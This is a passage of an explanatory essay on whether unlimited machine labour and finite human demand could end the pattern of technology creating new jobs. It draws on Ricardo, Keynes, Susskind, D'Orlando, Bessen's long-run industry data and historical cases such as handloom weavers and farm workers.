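# Why technology may stop creating new jobs if machine labour is unlimited and human demand is finite

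## The argument that technology creates new jobs, and the challenge to it

Technological unemployment is a lasting loss of work caused by machines replacing workers. The British economist John Maynard Keynes, who popularised the term around 1930, wrote that it arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. The economist Daniel Susskind repeats this definition in *Work, Out of Reach* (2026). The worry is much older than the term, and English workers smashed machines during the first industrial revolution. Economists have mostly replied that labour-saving machines make goods cheaper and people richer, and that richer people buy things that other people must make.

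The argument that technology creates new jobs has held up fairly well so far, at least over long periods. Artificial intelligence has reopened the question. Earlier machines did some tasks and left the rest to people, but AI systems and robots might eventually do the new tasks too, in practically any quantity. If people also want to buy only a limited amount, it isn't obvious where new jobs would come from.

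### How a cheaper shirt pays a cook

Suppose a factory employs 100 people at $30,000 a year each, and they make 100,000 shirts a year. Each shirt sells for $40, of which $30 goes to wages. The factory then installs machines that halve the labour needed for each shirt. Labour now costs $15 a shirt, the machines add $5, and competition pushes the price down to $30.

If customers still want only 100,000 shirts, 50 people lose their jobs and the factory's wage bill drops by $1.5 million. Customers now spend $3 million on shirts instead of $4 million. Suppose they spend the $1 million they save at restaurants, where it pays cooks and waiters and, through the restaurants' suppliers, farm workers and drivers. The remaining $500,000 of the wage savings goes to the firms that build and service the machines. If all of this money ends up as wages at the old rate, it supports about 33 jobs at restaurants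 and their suppliers and 17 in machinery. These 50 jobs replace the 50 lost at the factory, and customers get restaurant meals in addition to the same number of shirts.

The sum works out exactly because every dollar goes to wages. If only 60 cents of each dollar reached workers, the first round of spending would create 30 jobs, and the other 20 would depend on what owners and landlords did with their share.

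The shirt factory might also keep its own workers, but because each shirt takes half the labour, a 25% price cut would have to double sales. That requires a high price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%), and elasticity tends to fall as a market matures. The investor Albert Wenger makes the same calculation for AI on his blog, Continuations. He finds that if machines save 90% of the labour in a product, sales must grow tenfold to keep employment the same, which he thinks clearly won't happen for many products. The argument that technology creates new jobs therefore depends mostly on spending elsewhere in the economy.

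Economists call these routes back to employment compensation mechanisms. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts an early version from 1821, in which the Scottish economist McCulloch argued that falling prices would stimulate demand and that the growth in production would re-employ the displaced workers. In *The Innovation-Employment nexus* (2016), Calvino and Virgillito sort the later versions into six types, each with its own weak points.

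| Mechanism | Where the new work comes from | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | Firms hire people to build the machines | Machine-making still needs people, and the new machines do more than replace worn-out ones |
| Lower prices | Buyers purchase more, or spend the savings on other things | Firms compete, demand responds to price, and the cheaper goods matter in workers' budgets |
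| New investment | Firms put their extra profits into new capacity | They invest promptly, in real production that needs workers and not in financial assets |
| Lower wages | Displaced workers accept less, so hiring them pays again | Firms can go back from machines to people |
| Higher incomes | Workers receive part of the productivity gain and spend it | Workers have enough bargaining power to get it |
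| New products | New industries hire | The new products don't just take sales from old ones |

Several rows of the table rely on Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. It holds that producing goods generates the income to buy goods, so an economy as a whole can't suffer from too little demand. Say used the idea in his *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*. He wrote that if France grew twice as much food with no more farmers, 45 million people would be free for other occupations and would sell many of their manufactures to one another.

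The 50 shirt workers stop spending on the day they lose their pay, but the shirt buyers may not spend the money they save on dinner out that week. *Is R&D Good for Employment?* (Piva and Vivarelli, 2017) traces this objection to Thomas Malthus, Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi and John Stuart Mill. A labour-saving machine first removes the demand of the people it displaces, and the recovery has to start from that lower level. Firms can also hold on to their profits when they expect poor sales. The paper calls the assumption that firms reinvest everything at once "unacceptable", which seems fair for the short run. Over decades the delay matters less, because most income is eventually spent or invested.

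In 1995, Marco Vivarelli made an early attempt to measure the mechanisms, using Italian and American data for 1960 to 1988. He found that lower prices were the most effective in both countries. According to Calvino and Virgillito, even that mechanism made up for only part of the lost labour demand. In *Innovation and Employment* (2007), Vivarelli concluded from a survey of the literature that compensation always operates but that nobody can assume in advance that it will be complete.

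### The lump-of-labour fallacy

People who fear mass unemployment are often accused of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. The shirt example shows the error, because restaurant work grew as shirt-making work fell.

David George, a general partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge against AI pessimists in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (May 2026). He writes that human wants are "anything but fixed". When one thing becomes cheap, people move on to the next, and the lower price makes new products possible. His examples include the spreadsheet. By his count, the United States lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. His firm has billions of dollars in AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out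 in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, and would suffer if the public came to see AI as a job-killer. That is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make it wrong. Commentators with less at stake also use the argument. A Reuters column, *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, compares the stock market's panic over AI and jobs to the textbook fallacy, but warns that governments may react too slowly to short-term disruption.

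George concedes in a footnote that demand for some goods has limits. Households went quickly from no car to one and then two, but a third is probably overkill. He argues that pessimists about AI must believe demand for thinking has also reached its limit, which he finds absurd with so much left to do in robotics, space and biotechnology. He may well be right about how much work there will be, but that leaves open whether people or machines will do it.

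### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, saw that gap two centuries ago. For most of his career he held the optimistic view, and he describes his old reasoning in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings while demand only doubles, some of them must leave the trade. But their employers still have the capital that used to pay them, and will use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo was confident there would always be something else to make, because he agreed with Adam Smith that the stomach limits the desire for food while the desire for clothes, furniture and the like has "no limit or certain boundary". In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour.

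Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of the *Principles* to take this back. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the collapse of handloom weavers' wages probably swayed him, although no record shows when he changed his mind.

Ricardo made his new argument with a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces their wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of goods as usual. The capitalist is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000 to live on, only £5,500 of goods remains to pay workers, down from £13,000. Profit is unchanged, but the demand for labour has fallen by more than half.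 The workers' share of output also falls, from about 87% to 73%.

Ricardo thought the damage could be temporary. Cheaper goods would make it easier for capitalists to save, and they would use the savings to hire people again. He also thought that in practice inventions arrive gradually. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad. Capital invested in machinery at home would still create some jobs, since machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and people had to build it.

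Ricardo dropped that last assumption in two sentences of a letter to McCulloch dated 30 June 1821. According to the editor's notes in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, he had earlier persuaded McCulloch of the optimistic view. Ricardo now wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, "there would be no demand for labour", and only people who could buy or hire a machine would be entitled to consume anything. People without capital would have nothing to pay with, however much they wanted, so his argument does not depend on a limit to human wants.

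### Two separate premises

The modern challenge to the standard argument combines two claims that people often run together.

- **Finite demand:** people want only so much, so beyond some point extra production adds little or nothing that anyone will pay for.
- **Unlimited machine labour:** firms can expand machine work at low and falling cost, far beyond the size of the human workforce, and the machines can do newly invented tasks as well as old ones.

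The lump-of-labour charge is aimed at finite demand. It has much less force against unlimited machine labour, as a simple identity shows. Measure all the work that an economy does in the hours that people would need for it. Then:

human hours = total work × the share that people do

If total work grows tenfold, from 100 hours to 1,000, while the share that people do falls from 100% to 5%, human work drops to 50 hours. This example does not assume that the amount of work is fixed. To rule this outcome out, an optimist has to argue that the human share will not fall so far.

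Susskind accepts that technology increases the amount of work to be done, but denies that people must do the additional work. He calls the mistake of assuming they must the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy", as the Australian magazine HRM reports. His example is satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better at driving today but will make the software better once software drives the car.

Susskind makes the argument more formally in *Technological Unemployment* (2021). Technology has helped workers in the past by raising their productivity at the tasks they kept, by making the economy bigger, and by changing what it produces. Each of these raises demand for certain tasks, but it raises demand for people only while they can do those tasks more cheaply than machines can. There is no demand for even a very productive candle-maker once a machine makes the candles. Susskind also notes that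 many recent models build in the optimistic conclusion by assuming that people will have the advantage in any task technology creates. *Myth*, an essay from the think tank RethinkX, predicts instead that AI and humanoid robots will mostly help people who already have jobs for perhaps a decade, and will then take the new jobs too. This is a confident forecast, and the logic of the argument doesn't establish whether such machines will exist.

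If machines also do the new work, most of the compensation mechanisms fail for a similar reason. In *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI*, Fabio D'Orlando, an economist at the University of Cassino, examines thirteen mechanisms that markets set off by themselves and three that governments can choose. He imagines androids that can do any human job. When demand for machines rises, androids build them. Lower prices, higher incomes and new industries all increase production, but firms use androids for it. A shorter working week doesn't help either if firms have no reason to hire people at all. In the shirt example, if machines did most of the work in restaurants and machine shops, so that workers received 10 cents of each dollar instead of the whole dollar, the same $1.5 million of spending would support 5 jobs instead of 50.

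Lower wages are the exception among the market mechanisms, because people can always offer to work for less. In D'Orlando's model, firms prefer androids when an extra android adds more output per dollar of rent than an extra worker adds per dollar of wages. If one android does the work of α people and rents for *w*, firms will hire a person only at a wage of *w*/α or less. For example, if an android rents for $100 a day and does the work of 50 people, firms will pay a person at most $2 a day. Hiring more androids does not raise this ceiling, because androids and people do the same work, so their usefulness rises and falls together. If the ceiling is below what people need to live on, nobody takes a job, and D'Orlando calls this "full unemployment".

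D'Orlando offers this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. One weakness is that the model holds the price of output fixed, when an economy with such cheap labour would surely produce cheaper food and clothes. Whether $2 a day is a starvation wage would then depend mostly on land, energy and other things that androids can't produce in unlimited amounts.

### Whether the challenge needs both premises

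If demand is finite but machines still need people, total working time falls as productivity rises, because it takes fewer human hours to make everything that anyone wants. This need not be a disaster. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Fortune, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok says that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. The total hours are the same, since 60 people working 40 hours and 100 people working 24 hours both supply 2,400 hours, but the two cases differ in who gets the leisure and who gets the income. Keynes expected the working week to fall to 15 hours by 2030, but so far he has been wrong, largely because people found more things to want.

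If wants are endless but machine labour is available in any amount at a low price, production keeps growing, but firms still have no reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same job. Unlimited machine labour can therefore hurt workers even when demand is not finite, which makes it the more damaging of the two premises.

Real machines can never supply unlimited labour, but if demand is finite, they only need to supply enough to do all the work people want done. Suppose the people in a small economy want 1,000 hours of work done each day and can supply 100 of those hours themselves. If machines can supply only 500 hours, people can still earn something by doing part of the remaining work, even if machines would do it better. This is the argument from comparative advantage. It no longer applies once machines can supply all 1,000 hours. If demand always grew ahead of what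 machines could supply, there would always be work left for people.

Both premises also share an exception. People may want some things, such as a live concert, partly because a person provides them. Machines can't supply those, however capable they become.

### Jobs, pay and the labour share

"Bad for workers" can mean that fewer people have jobs, that jobs pay less, or that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls. Employment, pay and the labour share can move in different directions. The table starts with an economy of 100 workers and shows three ways automation might change it, with all sums in dollars a week.

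| | People in work | Pay per worker | Total pay | National income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 600 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| Pay rises, share falls | 100 | 900 | 90,000 | 200,000 | 45% |
| Everyone keeps a job at half the pay | 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 200,000 | 15% |
| Half lose their jobs, the rest earn more | 50 | 1,500 | 75,000 | 125,000 | 60% |

An optimist could point to full employment in the third row, and a pessimist could point to the falling labour share in the second, even though every worker there is 50% better off.

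Real occupations split in this way too. George cites figures from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe, showing that payrolls at American travel agencies are about half what they were in 2000. Average weekly earnings there rose from 87% of the overall average to 99%. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. They find that computerising routine tasks moved employment and wages in opposite directions within each occupation, and that the pattern in one occupation was the reverse of the other. They argue that the effects depend on which tasks the machine takes over. If it takes the simple ones, the remaining work requires more expertise, and less expert workers drop out.

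George also argues that productivity gains should raise demand for labour because they make labour more valuable. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that this doesn't follow, because output per worker is an average, while a firm deciding whether to hire looks at what one more worker would add. If a warehouse replaces nine of its ten workers with robots, output per worker rises sharply, but hiring a second worker might add nothing. They say automation can still raise wages if it leads to enough hiring in tasks that machines have not taken over, or if it comes with new tasks for people, though even then it tends to lower labour's share of income.

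Susskind treats joblessness as the most extreme result of a fall in demand for human work. Pay and job quality can worsen long before the number of jobs falls, and people stop working altogether only when pay drops low enough. The unemployment rate could therefore look normal even after demand had fallen substantially.

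## Two centuries of cloth, steel and car making

The shirt factory in the earlier example could have kept all its workers only by doubling its sales. In the 19th century, demand for cloth grew more than enough to keep American cotton mill workers employed. Output per hour of work rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much work. In the late 20th century the mills were still raising output per hour at a similar rate, but most of their jobs disappeared.

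James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, tries to explain why jobs in these industries grew and then shrank in *Automation and Jobs* (2017). He argues that machines add jobs to an industry while people still want much more of what it makes, and remove them once people have nearly enough.

### The rise and fall of three industries

Bessen assembled up to two centuries of American data on cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles. He measured output in yards of cloth (including synthetics from 1930), short tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He included cloth that families wove at home, which he puts at 9.6 million yards in 1820. To get consumption per person, he added net imports to output and divided by the population. To get productivity, he divided output by the hours of production workers, which leaves out managers and designers. He made almost no adjustment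 for quality, so a car built in 2007 counts the same as one built in 1910.

Employment in cloth, steel and car making grew for decades while productivity rose, then fell while productivity kept rising. Car-making jobs peaked nearly a century after textile jobs. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers in the United States fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in mills weaving broad cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the basic steel industry.

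The economist William Baumol's well-known theory may explain why manufacturing's share of jobs fell, but it doesn't explain why the share first rose. According to the theory, manufacturing loses its share of jobs because its productivity grows faster than that of services. In the second half of the 19th century, output per hour rose by 2.3% to 2.6% a year on American farms growing corn, oats and wheat, and by 3% a year in cotton textiles and steel. If faster productivity growth drove workers out, they should have moved from factories to farms, but they moved from farms to factories. Productivity growth also didn't suddenly speed up when the job losses began. In a later summary of his work, Bessen notes that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling.

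Growing incomes don't explain the pattern by themselves either. Richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on necessities such as cloth, yet Americans' demand for cloth soared as they got richer in the 19th century. Prices also changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per person rose about 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell to roughly a thousandth of its original level. Consumption took off after particular inventions: the power loom, which reached American mills in 1814, the Bessemer steelmaking process in 1856 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913.

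### Why an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line

Bessen's model needs only two equations. Suppose a worker earns a wage *w* per hour and makes *A* yards of cloth per hour. If competition pushes the price *p* down to the cost of labour, then

p = w/A

If people buy D(p) yards at that price, the hours of work *L* that the industry needs are

L = D(p)/A

Now let productivity rise by 1% while wages stay the same. The price falls by about 1%. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, people buy about ε% more cloth, but each yard takes about 1% less labour. Employment therefore changes by about (ε − 1)%. In the notation of calculus,

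d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1

Jobs grow if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Faster productivity growth speeds up either change but doesn't affect its direction. This contradicts the common belief that rapid technical change is more dangerous to jobs than slow change.

The shirt factory needed a demand elasticity of about 2.4 to keep its workers, because the cost of its machines kept the price of a shirt from falling as much as the labour needed to make it. An elasticity of 1 is enough to preserve jobs only if the price falls in proportion to the labour saved. Bessen checked whether this happened in cloth and steel, and found that output per hour moved closely with the ratio of wages to prices, with a correlation of 0.98 for cloth and 0.88 for steel. The main exception was steel between 1974 and 1982, when energy and materials became more expensive.

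He then estimated the elasticity at the start and end of each industry's record. The last column of the table shows 2^(ε − 1), the factor by which employment would change if productivity doubled and the elasticity, ε, stayed constant.

| Industry | Year | Elasticity | Employment multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 1810 | 2.13 | 2.2 |
| Cotton textiles | 1995 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | 5.6 |
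| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 1910 | 6.77 | 55 |
| Motor vehicles | 2007 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

Doubling output per hour more than doubles the number of jobs when the elasticity is 2.13, but removes nearly half of them when it is 0.02, because people buy almost no extra cloth. The figure of 55 for early car making would have been a poor basis for a forecast, because halving car prices would have brought in many of the people who had not yet bought a car, and the elasticity would have dropped as prices fell.

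The first number has some independent support. In a companion paper for historians, *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen notes that Robert Zevin, who studied the early New England mills, had guessed an initial elasticity of about 2.5. Zevin attributed most of the growth in demand to the settlement of the American West. He also noticed that the elasticity later fell, but did not explain why.

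### How a market fills up

Bessen takes his explanation from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people put the same material to uses of very different value. If stone gets cheaper, builders who already use it save money, and others start to use it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. Similarly, Bessen describes the average American adult in the early 19th century as having one set of clothes, so when cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the middle of the 20th century most people had full closets, and the extra cloth went into curtains and upholstery.

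In the model, people buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. If F(p) is the share of all possible uses worth less than *p*, then demand, as a fraction of its maximum, is

D(p) = 1 − F(p)

Suppose a household could use 100 yards of cloth a year, and the value of each yard falls evenly from $10 for the first to nothing for the last. Weavers earn $10 an hour. The table shows how the household's demand changes as weavers become more productive.

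| Yards made per hour | Price per yard | Yards bought | Elasticity | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $8.00 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | $5.00 | 50 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | $2.00 | 80 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 10 | $1.00 | 90 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 100 | $0.10 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

At $8, a 10% price cut adds 8 yards to the 20 the household already buys, an increase of 40%. At $1, a 10% cut adds 1 yard to 90. As the price drops, working hours rise until it reaches $5 and then fall. Since all the money goes to weavers at a fixed wage, hours are highest when the household spends the most on cloth.

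The even spread of values makes the sums easy, but the result doesn't depend on it. Bessen proves that demand is elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones for several common distributions, including the bell curve and the lognormal, which is lopsided with a long tail of high values. He used the lognormal for his estimates.

The last row of the table points to a more general result. Let *M* be the most cloth that people would take even if it were free. Demand can never exceed *M*, so

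L = D(p)/A ≤ M/A

As *A* grows without limit, *M/A* shrinks towards zero, and employment in the industry must shrink with it. If *M* is 100 yards, the household's cloth takes at most 10 hours of work when a weaver makes 10 yards an hour, and at most 6 minutes when a weaver makes 1,000. This holds whatever the elasticity was along the way. Population growth and new uses for cloth raise *M*, but if productivity keeps growing faster than *M*, they only postpone the decline. Without a maximum, employment would rise forever if the elasticity stayed above 1.

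The argument therefore depends on whether demand has a maximum. Bessen's fitted curves level off at about 133 yards of cloth and 0.68 short tons of steel per person per year. When he used prices and wages instead of productivity, they levelled off at 184 yards and 1.32 tons, with wide margins of error. This kind of curve always has a maximum, so a good fit can't prove that demand has one. The data are much better evidence that demand flattened than that it will never rise again.

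### How far the evidence reaches

The model's predictions closely match employment in the three industries. For 1950, it predicts 336,000 textile production workers, when there were actually 350,000, and 514,000 steelworkers, when there were 550,000. It misses the drop in employment during the Great Depression and the unusually heavy hiring by vehicle makers during the Second World War, but a model of long-run demand would not be expected to capture those changes.

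The fit is less impressive than it looks, because consumption and productivity both rose for a century or more, and almost any curve that rises and then levels off will fit two such series fairly well. Bessen found that replacing productivity with the calendar year gave very similar predictions for textiles and steel. This reassured him that sudden shifts in demand had not distorted his results. It also means that the effect of cheaper cloth is hard to separate in the data from the effects of other steady changes over the same period, such as the growth of cities.

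Some of the early growth also took work from other trades. American production of carriages, buggies and sulkies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921 as people switched to cars. The car makers' records show the new jobs but not those lost in carriage making.

Trade also contributed to the later decline. Bessen compared actual job losses with those the model predicts from productivity and demand alone. Those two factors account for 71% of the production jobs lost in textiles between 1950 and 2011 and 80% of those lost in steel, but only 35% of the textile jobs lost after 1995. Americans were buying clothes sewn abroad from foreign cloth, and the mills lost their customers when the American clothing industry collapsed. Imports of cloth itself mattered less, since net imports in 2005 were still only about 9% of domestic production. Someone who looked only at the last few decades could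 blame machines for jobs that went overseas, or blame trade for the much larger number lost earlier.

The model also covers one industry at a time. It treats cloth as a small part of the economy and doesn't track where former mill workers went next, so employment in an industry could fall to zero without causing lasting unemployment. It takes the wage as given, although a change affecting every industry at once would surely alter wages. Because the model assumes that the price equals the cost of labour, workers receive everything customers spend. That assumption is harmless for counting jobs in a cotton mill, but it means the model can't show whether the labour share rises or falls.

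### Later tests of the pattern

If demand for manufactured goods is closer to its limit than demand for services, computers should have eliminated more jobs in factories than elsewhere. Bessen tested this with surveys of computer use at work in 227 industries, following their employment from 1984 to 2007. In manufacturing, computer use was associated with a loss of about 3% of jobs a year. In other industries it was associated with growth of about 1% a year, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

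When he compared each industry only with its own past, computer use was associated with slower job growth in both groups, but much more strongly in manufacturing. He then tried to rule out the possibility that fast-growing industries simply buy more computers. With that adjustment, computer use was associated with faster job growth outside manufacturing and had no clear effect within it, but the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant. The results are mostly in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weaker evidence than the long industry records.

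Blien, Ludewig and Rossen (2023) ran a broader test in *Contradictory effects of technological change across developed countries*, using industry data from nine countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They estimated the price elasticity of demand for each industry and country, allowing it to change over time, and then estimated how the effect of productivity growth on employment varied with that elasticity. The results matched the theory. Demand was generally inelastic, so productivity growth reduced employment moderately. This suggests that many industries in rich countries are already past their peak in employment. The estimate isn't the net effect on the whole economy, though, because they account separately for growth in national income, which raises demand and is partly a result of productivity growth.

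*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the usual models of growth leave out differences in demand between industries. If AI mostly affects industries whose products people don't want much more of, it could harm job growth more than those models suggest.

Across countries, manufacturing's share of employment also tends to rise with income and then fall. *Premature deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2016) finds that the share now peaks at a lower level, and at much lower incomes, than it did in the first countries to industrialise. Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods have largely escaped this trend. Demand at home can't explain why exporters did better, so the rise and fall of a country's manufacturing jobs depends on what it can sell abroad as well as on how many clothes and cars its own people want.

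### When machines replace the worker entirely

In the equation L = D(p)/A, every yard of cloth needs some human labour, however productive machines make each worker. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) defends this assumption with a count of occupations. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, most still existed in some form in 2010. Some, such as boarding-house keeper, had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, and others, such as telegraph operator, because a different technology made them obsolete. Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because a machine took over the job.

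Fox News, in *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, reports that 32 other occupations disappeared because of falling demand and five because of obsolescence. It adds that the automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took about five decades to get comfortable riding in one. The elevator operator's job therefore lasted long after a machine could do all of it.

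The count is good evidence that occupations were rarely automated completely, but only weak evidence that automation was harmless. An occupation that shrinks by 95%, as employment in the textile mills did between 1958 and 2011, is still counted as surviving. The distinction between automation and obsolescence is also debatable, since a telegraph operator replaced by a newer technology lost the job under either label.

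Under partial automation, demand has continued to matter for jobs because people still do the remaining tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) distinguish partial from full automation using a model in which workers divide their time among tasks. A tool that files expense reports for academic economists frees them to do more of their other work, and demand for economists may even rise. A technology that covers all of an occupation's tasks sharply reduces demand for the people in it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the same condition to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Cheaper work creates more jobs only if demand responds strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the people doing the work.

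The dividing line moves when machines can fill whole jobs, according to a simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) in which AI workers compete with people for positions. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, mostly because firms hire fewer people and partly because they dismiss some. With elasticities of 4 and 8, it rises by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. In Bessen's model an elasticity of 1.5 would have added jobs, because extra sales always need extra human work. In the simulation AI can take the new positions too, so firms have to grow much faster for people to keep their jobs. AI does about a third of the work whether elasticity is low or high. If the supply of AI workers were much larger, firms would presumably have to grow faster still. No one has yet observed a labour market like this one.

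Bessen limits his conclusions about AI to the 10 or 20 years after 2018. He expected AI to take over parts of most jobs in that period but all of only a few, such as some driving and warehouse work, and he expected the main difficulty to be moving workers between occupations. He does not look further ahead because AI may become able to replace people completely in many more occupations. More demand for the product would then create no jobs in those occupations, because there "isn't any demand for humans". For instance, even a hundredfold increase in elevator rides would not bring back elevator operators.

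His other reason is that markets which respond strongly to lower prices today, perhaps including finance and health care, might become saturated. Rapid progress would make this happen sooner. Productivity in cotton textiles grew by 2.9% a year from 1820 to 1995, a roughly 150-fold increase over 175 years. At 20% a year, an industry would achieve the same increase in about 27 years. It would add jobs faster at first, but its workers would see employment decline within a single career.

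## Farm workers, handloom weavers, telephone operators and horses

Bessen's industry records show when the cotton and steel mills stopped needing workers, but not where the workers went. Whether the economy found new work for them depends on whether one follows the workers themselves or their children. If a farm labourer loses his job to a tractor and his daughter becomes a typist, the economy has found a new use for labour within a generation, even if he never finds steady work again.

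American farm workers, British handloom weavers, American telephone operators and working horses often come up in debates about automation. They became well-known examples because the changes were so large, so they can't show how often displaced workers find other jobs. The machines that replaced the farm workers, weavers and operators could do only a small part of what people can do, whereas the machines that replaced horses could do nearly all the work horses did.

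### Farming

In 1900, about 41% of American workers were in farming. The US Department of Agriculture puts the share at 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. Tractors, fertiliser and better seed let far fewer people grow far more food, and people didn't eat enough extra food to keep everyone employed in farming. Yet the unemployment rate was about 5% in 1900 and 4% in 2000, because the rest of the economy absorbed the labour that farming no longer needed.

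Between 1910 and 1930 the number of people working on farms fell by less than a tenth, from about 13.6 million to 12.5 million, and farming's share of employment shrank mostly because other employment grew. Over the next 40 years the number of farm workers fell by 8 million, while employers outside farming added about 40 million jobs. Less than a quarter of those jobs were in manufacturing, and most of the others were in shops, offices, schools, hospitals and government.

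Spending has also shifted toward services. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) notes that most American consumer spending went to physical goods in 1929, while roughly two-thirds now goes to services. Service industries also pay workers a larger share of the value they produce.

Much of the adjustment happened between generations, as farmers' children took jobs in towns and older farmers retired. It was harder for people who had to leave farming mid-career, such as the Black tenant farmers in the South whom mechanical cotton pickers displaced after the Second World War.

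A count of people also overstates how much labour the economy absorbed, because the working week became shorter. Wassily Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, points out that the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. At 67 hours each, 63 people could have done the work that 100 people did at 42 hours. Leontief called this shortening of the week a benign, voluntary form of technological unemployment. He was worried because it had then stopped, with the week still at 41.8 hours in 1977.

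### Handloom weavers

Spinning machines at first made handloom weavers prosperous. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and Acemoglu and Johnson describe how many displaced spinners took up the handloom, which was easy to learn and could be used at home. Cotton workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but then gave up, probably because they could find work as weavers. In this case, many of the displaced workers themselves found new work fairly quickly.

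The power loom had a very different effect. The table shows the number of workers in the British cotton industry and their weekly pay in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Weekly pay of a handloom weaver | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Weekly pay of a factory worker | 121 | 124 |

The number of weavers rose by 30%, but their combined weekly earnings fell from about £184,000 to £99,000. Judged by employment alone, the trade would have looked healthy. A weaver's real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of its level in the best years before 1800. Weavers reputedly worked four days a week in those best years, but by the 1830s they were working perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for much less.

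Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but it can't have been the only cause at first. Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when 240,000 people still wove by hand. Pay had already fallen a long way by 1820, and the steady arrival of new weavers in a trade that almost anyone could enter must have contributed. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

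About 240,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1831. Some weavers hated factory discipline, and the historian David Landes stresses their stubbornness, but they also had few other places to work. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Spinning was already mechanised, and farming, building and mining offered little growth in pay.

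Britain had no mass unemployment in these years, and other industries took on more workers as farming's share of employment fell. Pay took much longer to rise. On the price index that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, average real wages were roughly flat until the 1820s and began a steady rise only in the 1830s. The economic historian Gregory Clark's index gives a more favourable picture. Even workers in the cotton factories saw little increase between about 1820 and 1850. Gains became widespread only after that, when a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been over 64.

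Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the eventual improvement partly to new kinds of work. Railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs, which looms could not do. They also credit trade unions and the wider right to vote, since higher productivity had not raised wages while workers had little bargaining power.

### Telephone operators

In 1910, a telephone caller asked an operator, usually a young woman, to connect the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. The telephone company AT&T then began replacing its operators with mechanical switches, which connected local calls when the caller turned a dial. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to the operators and, separately, to the young women who would have followed them into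 the job.

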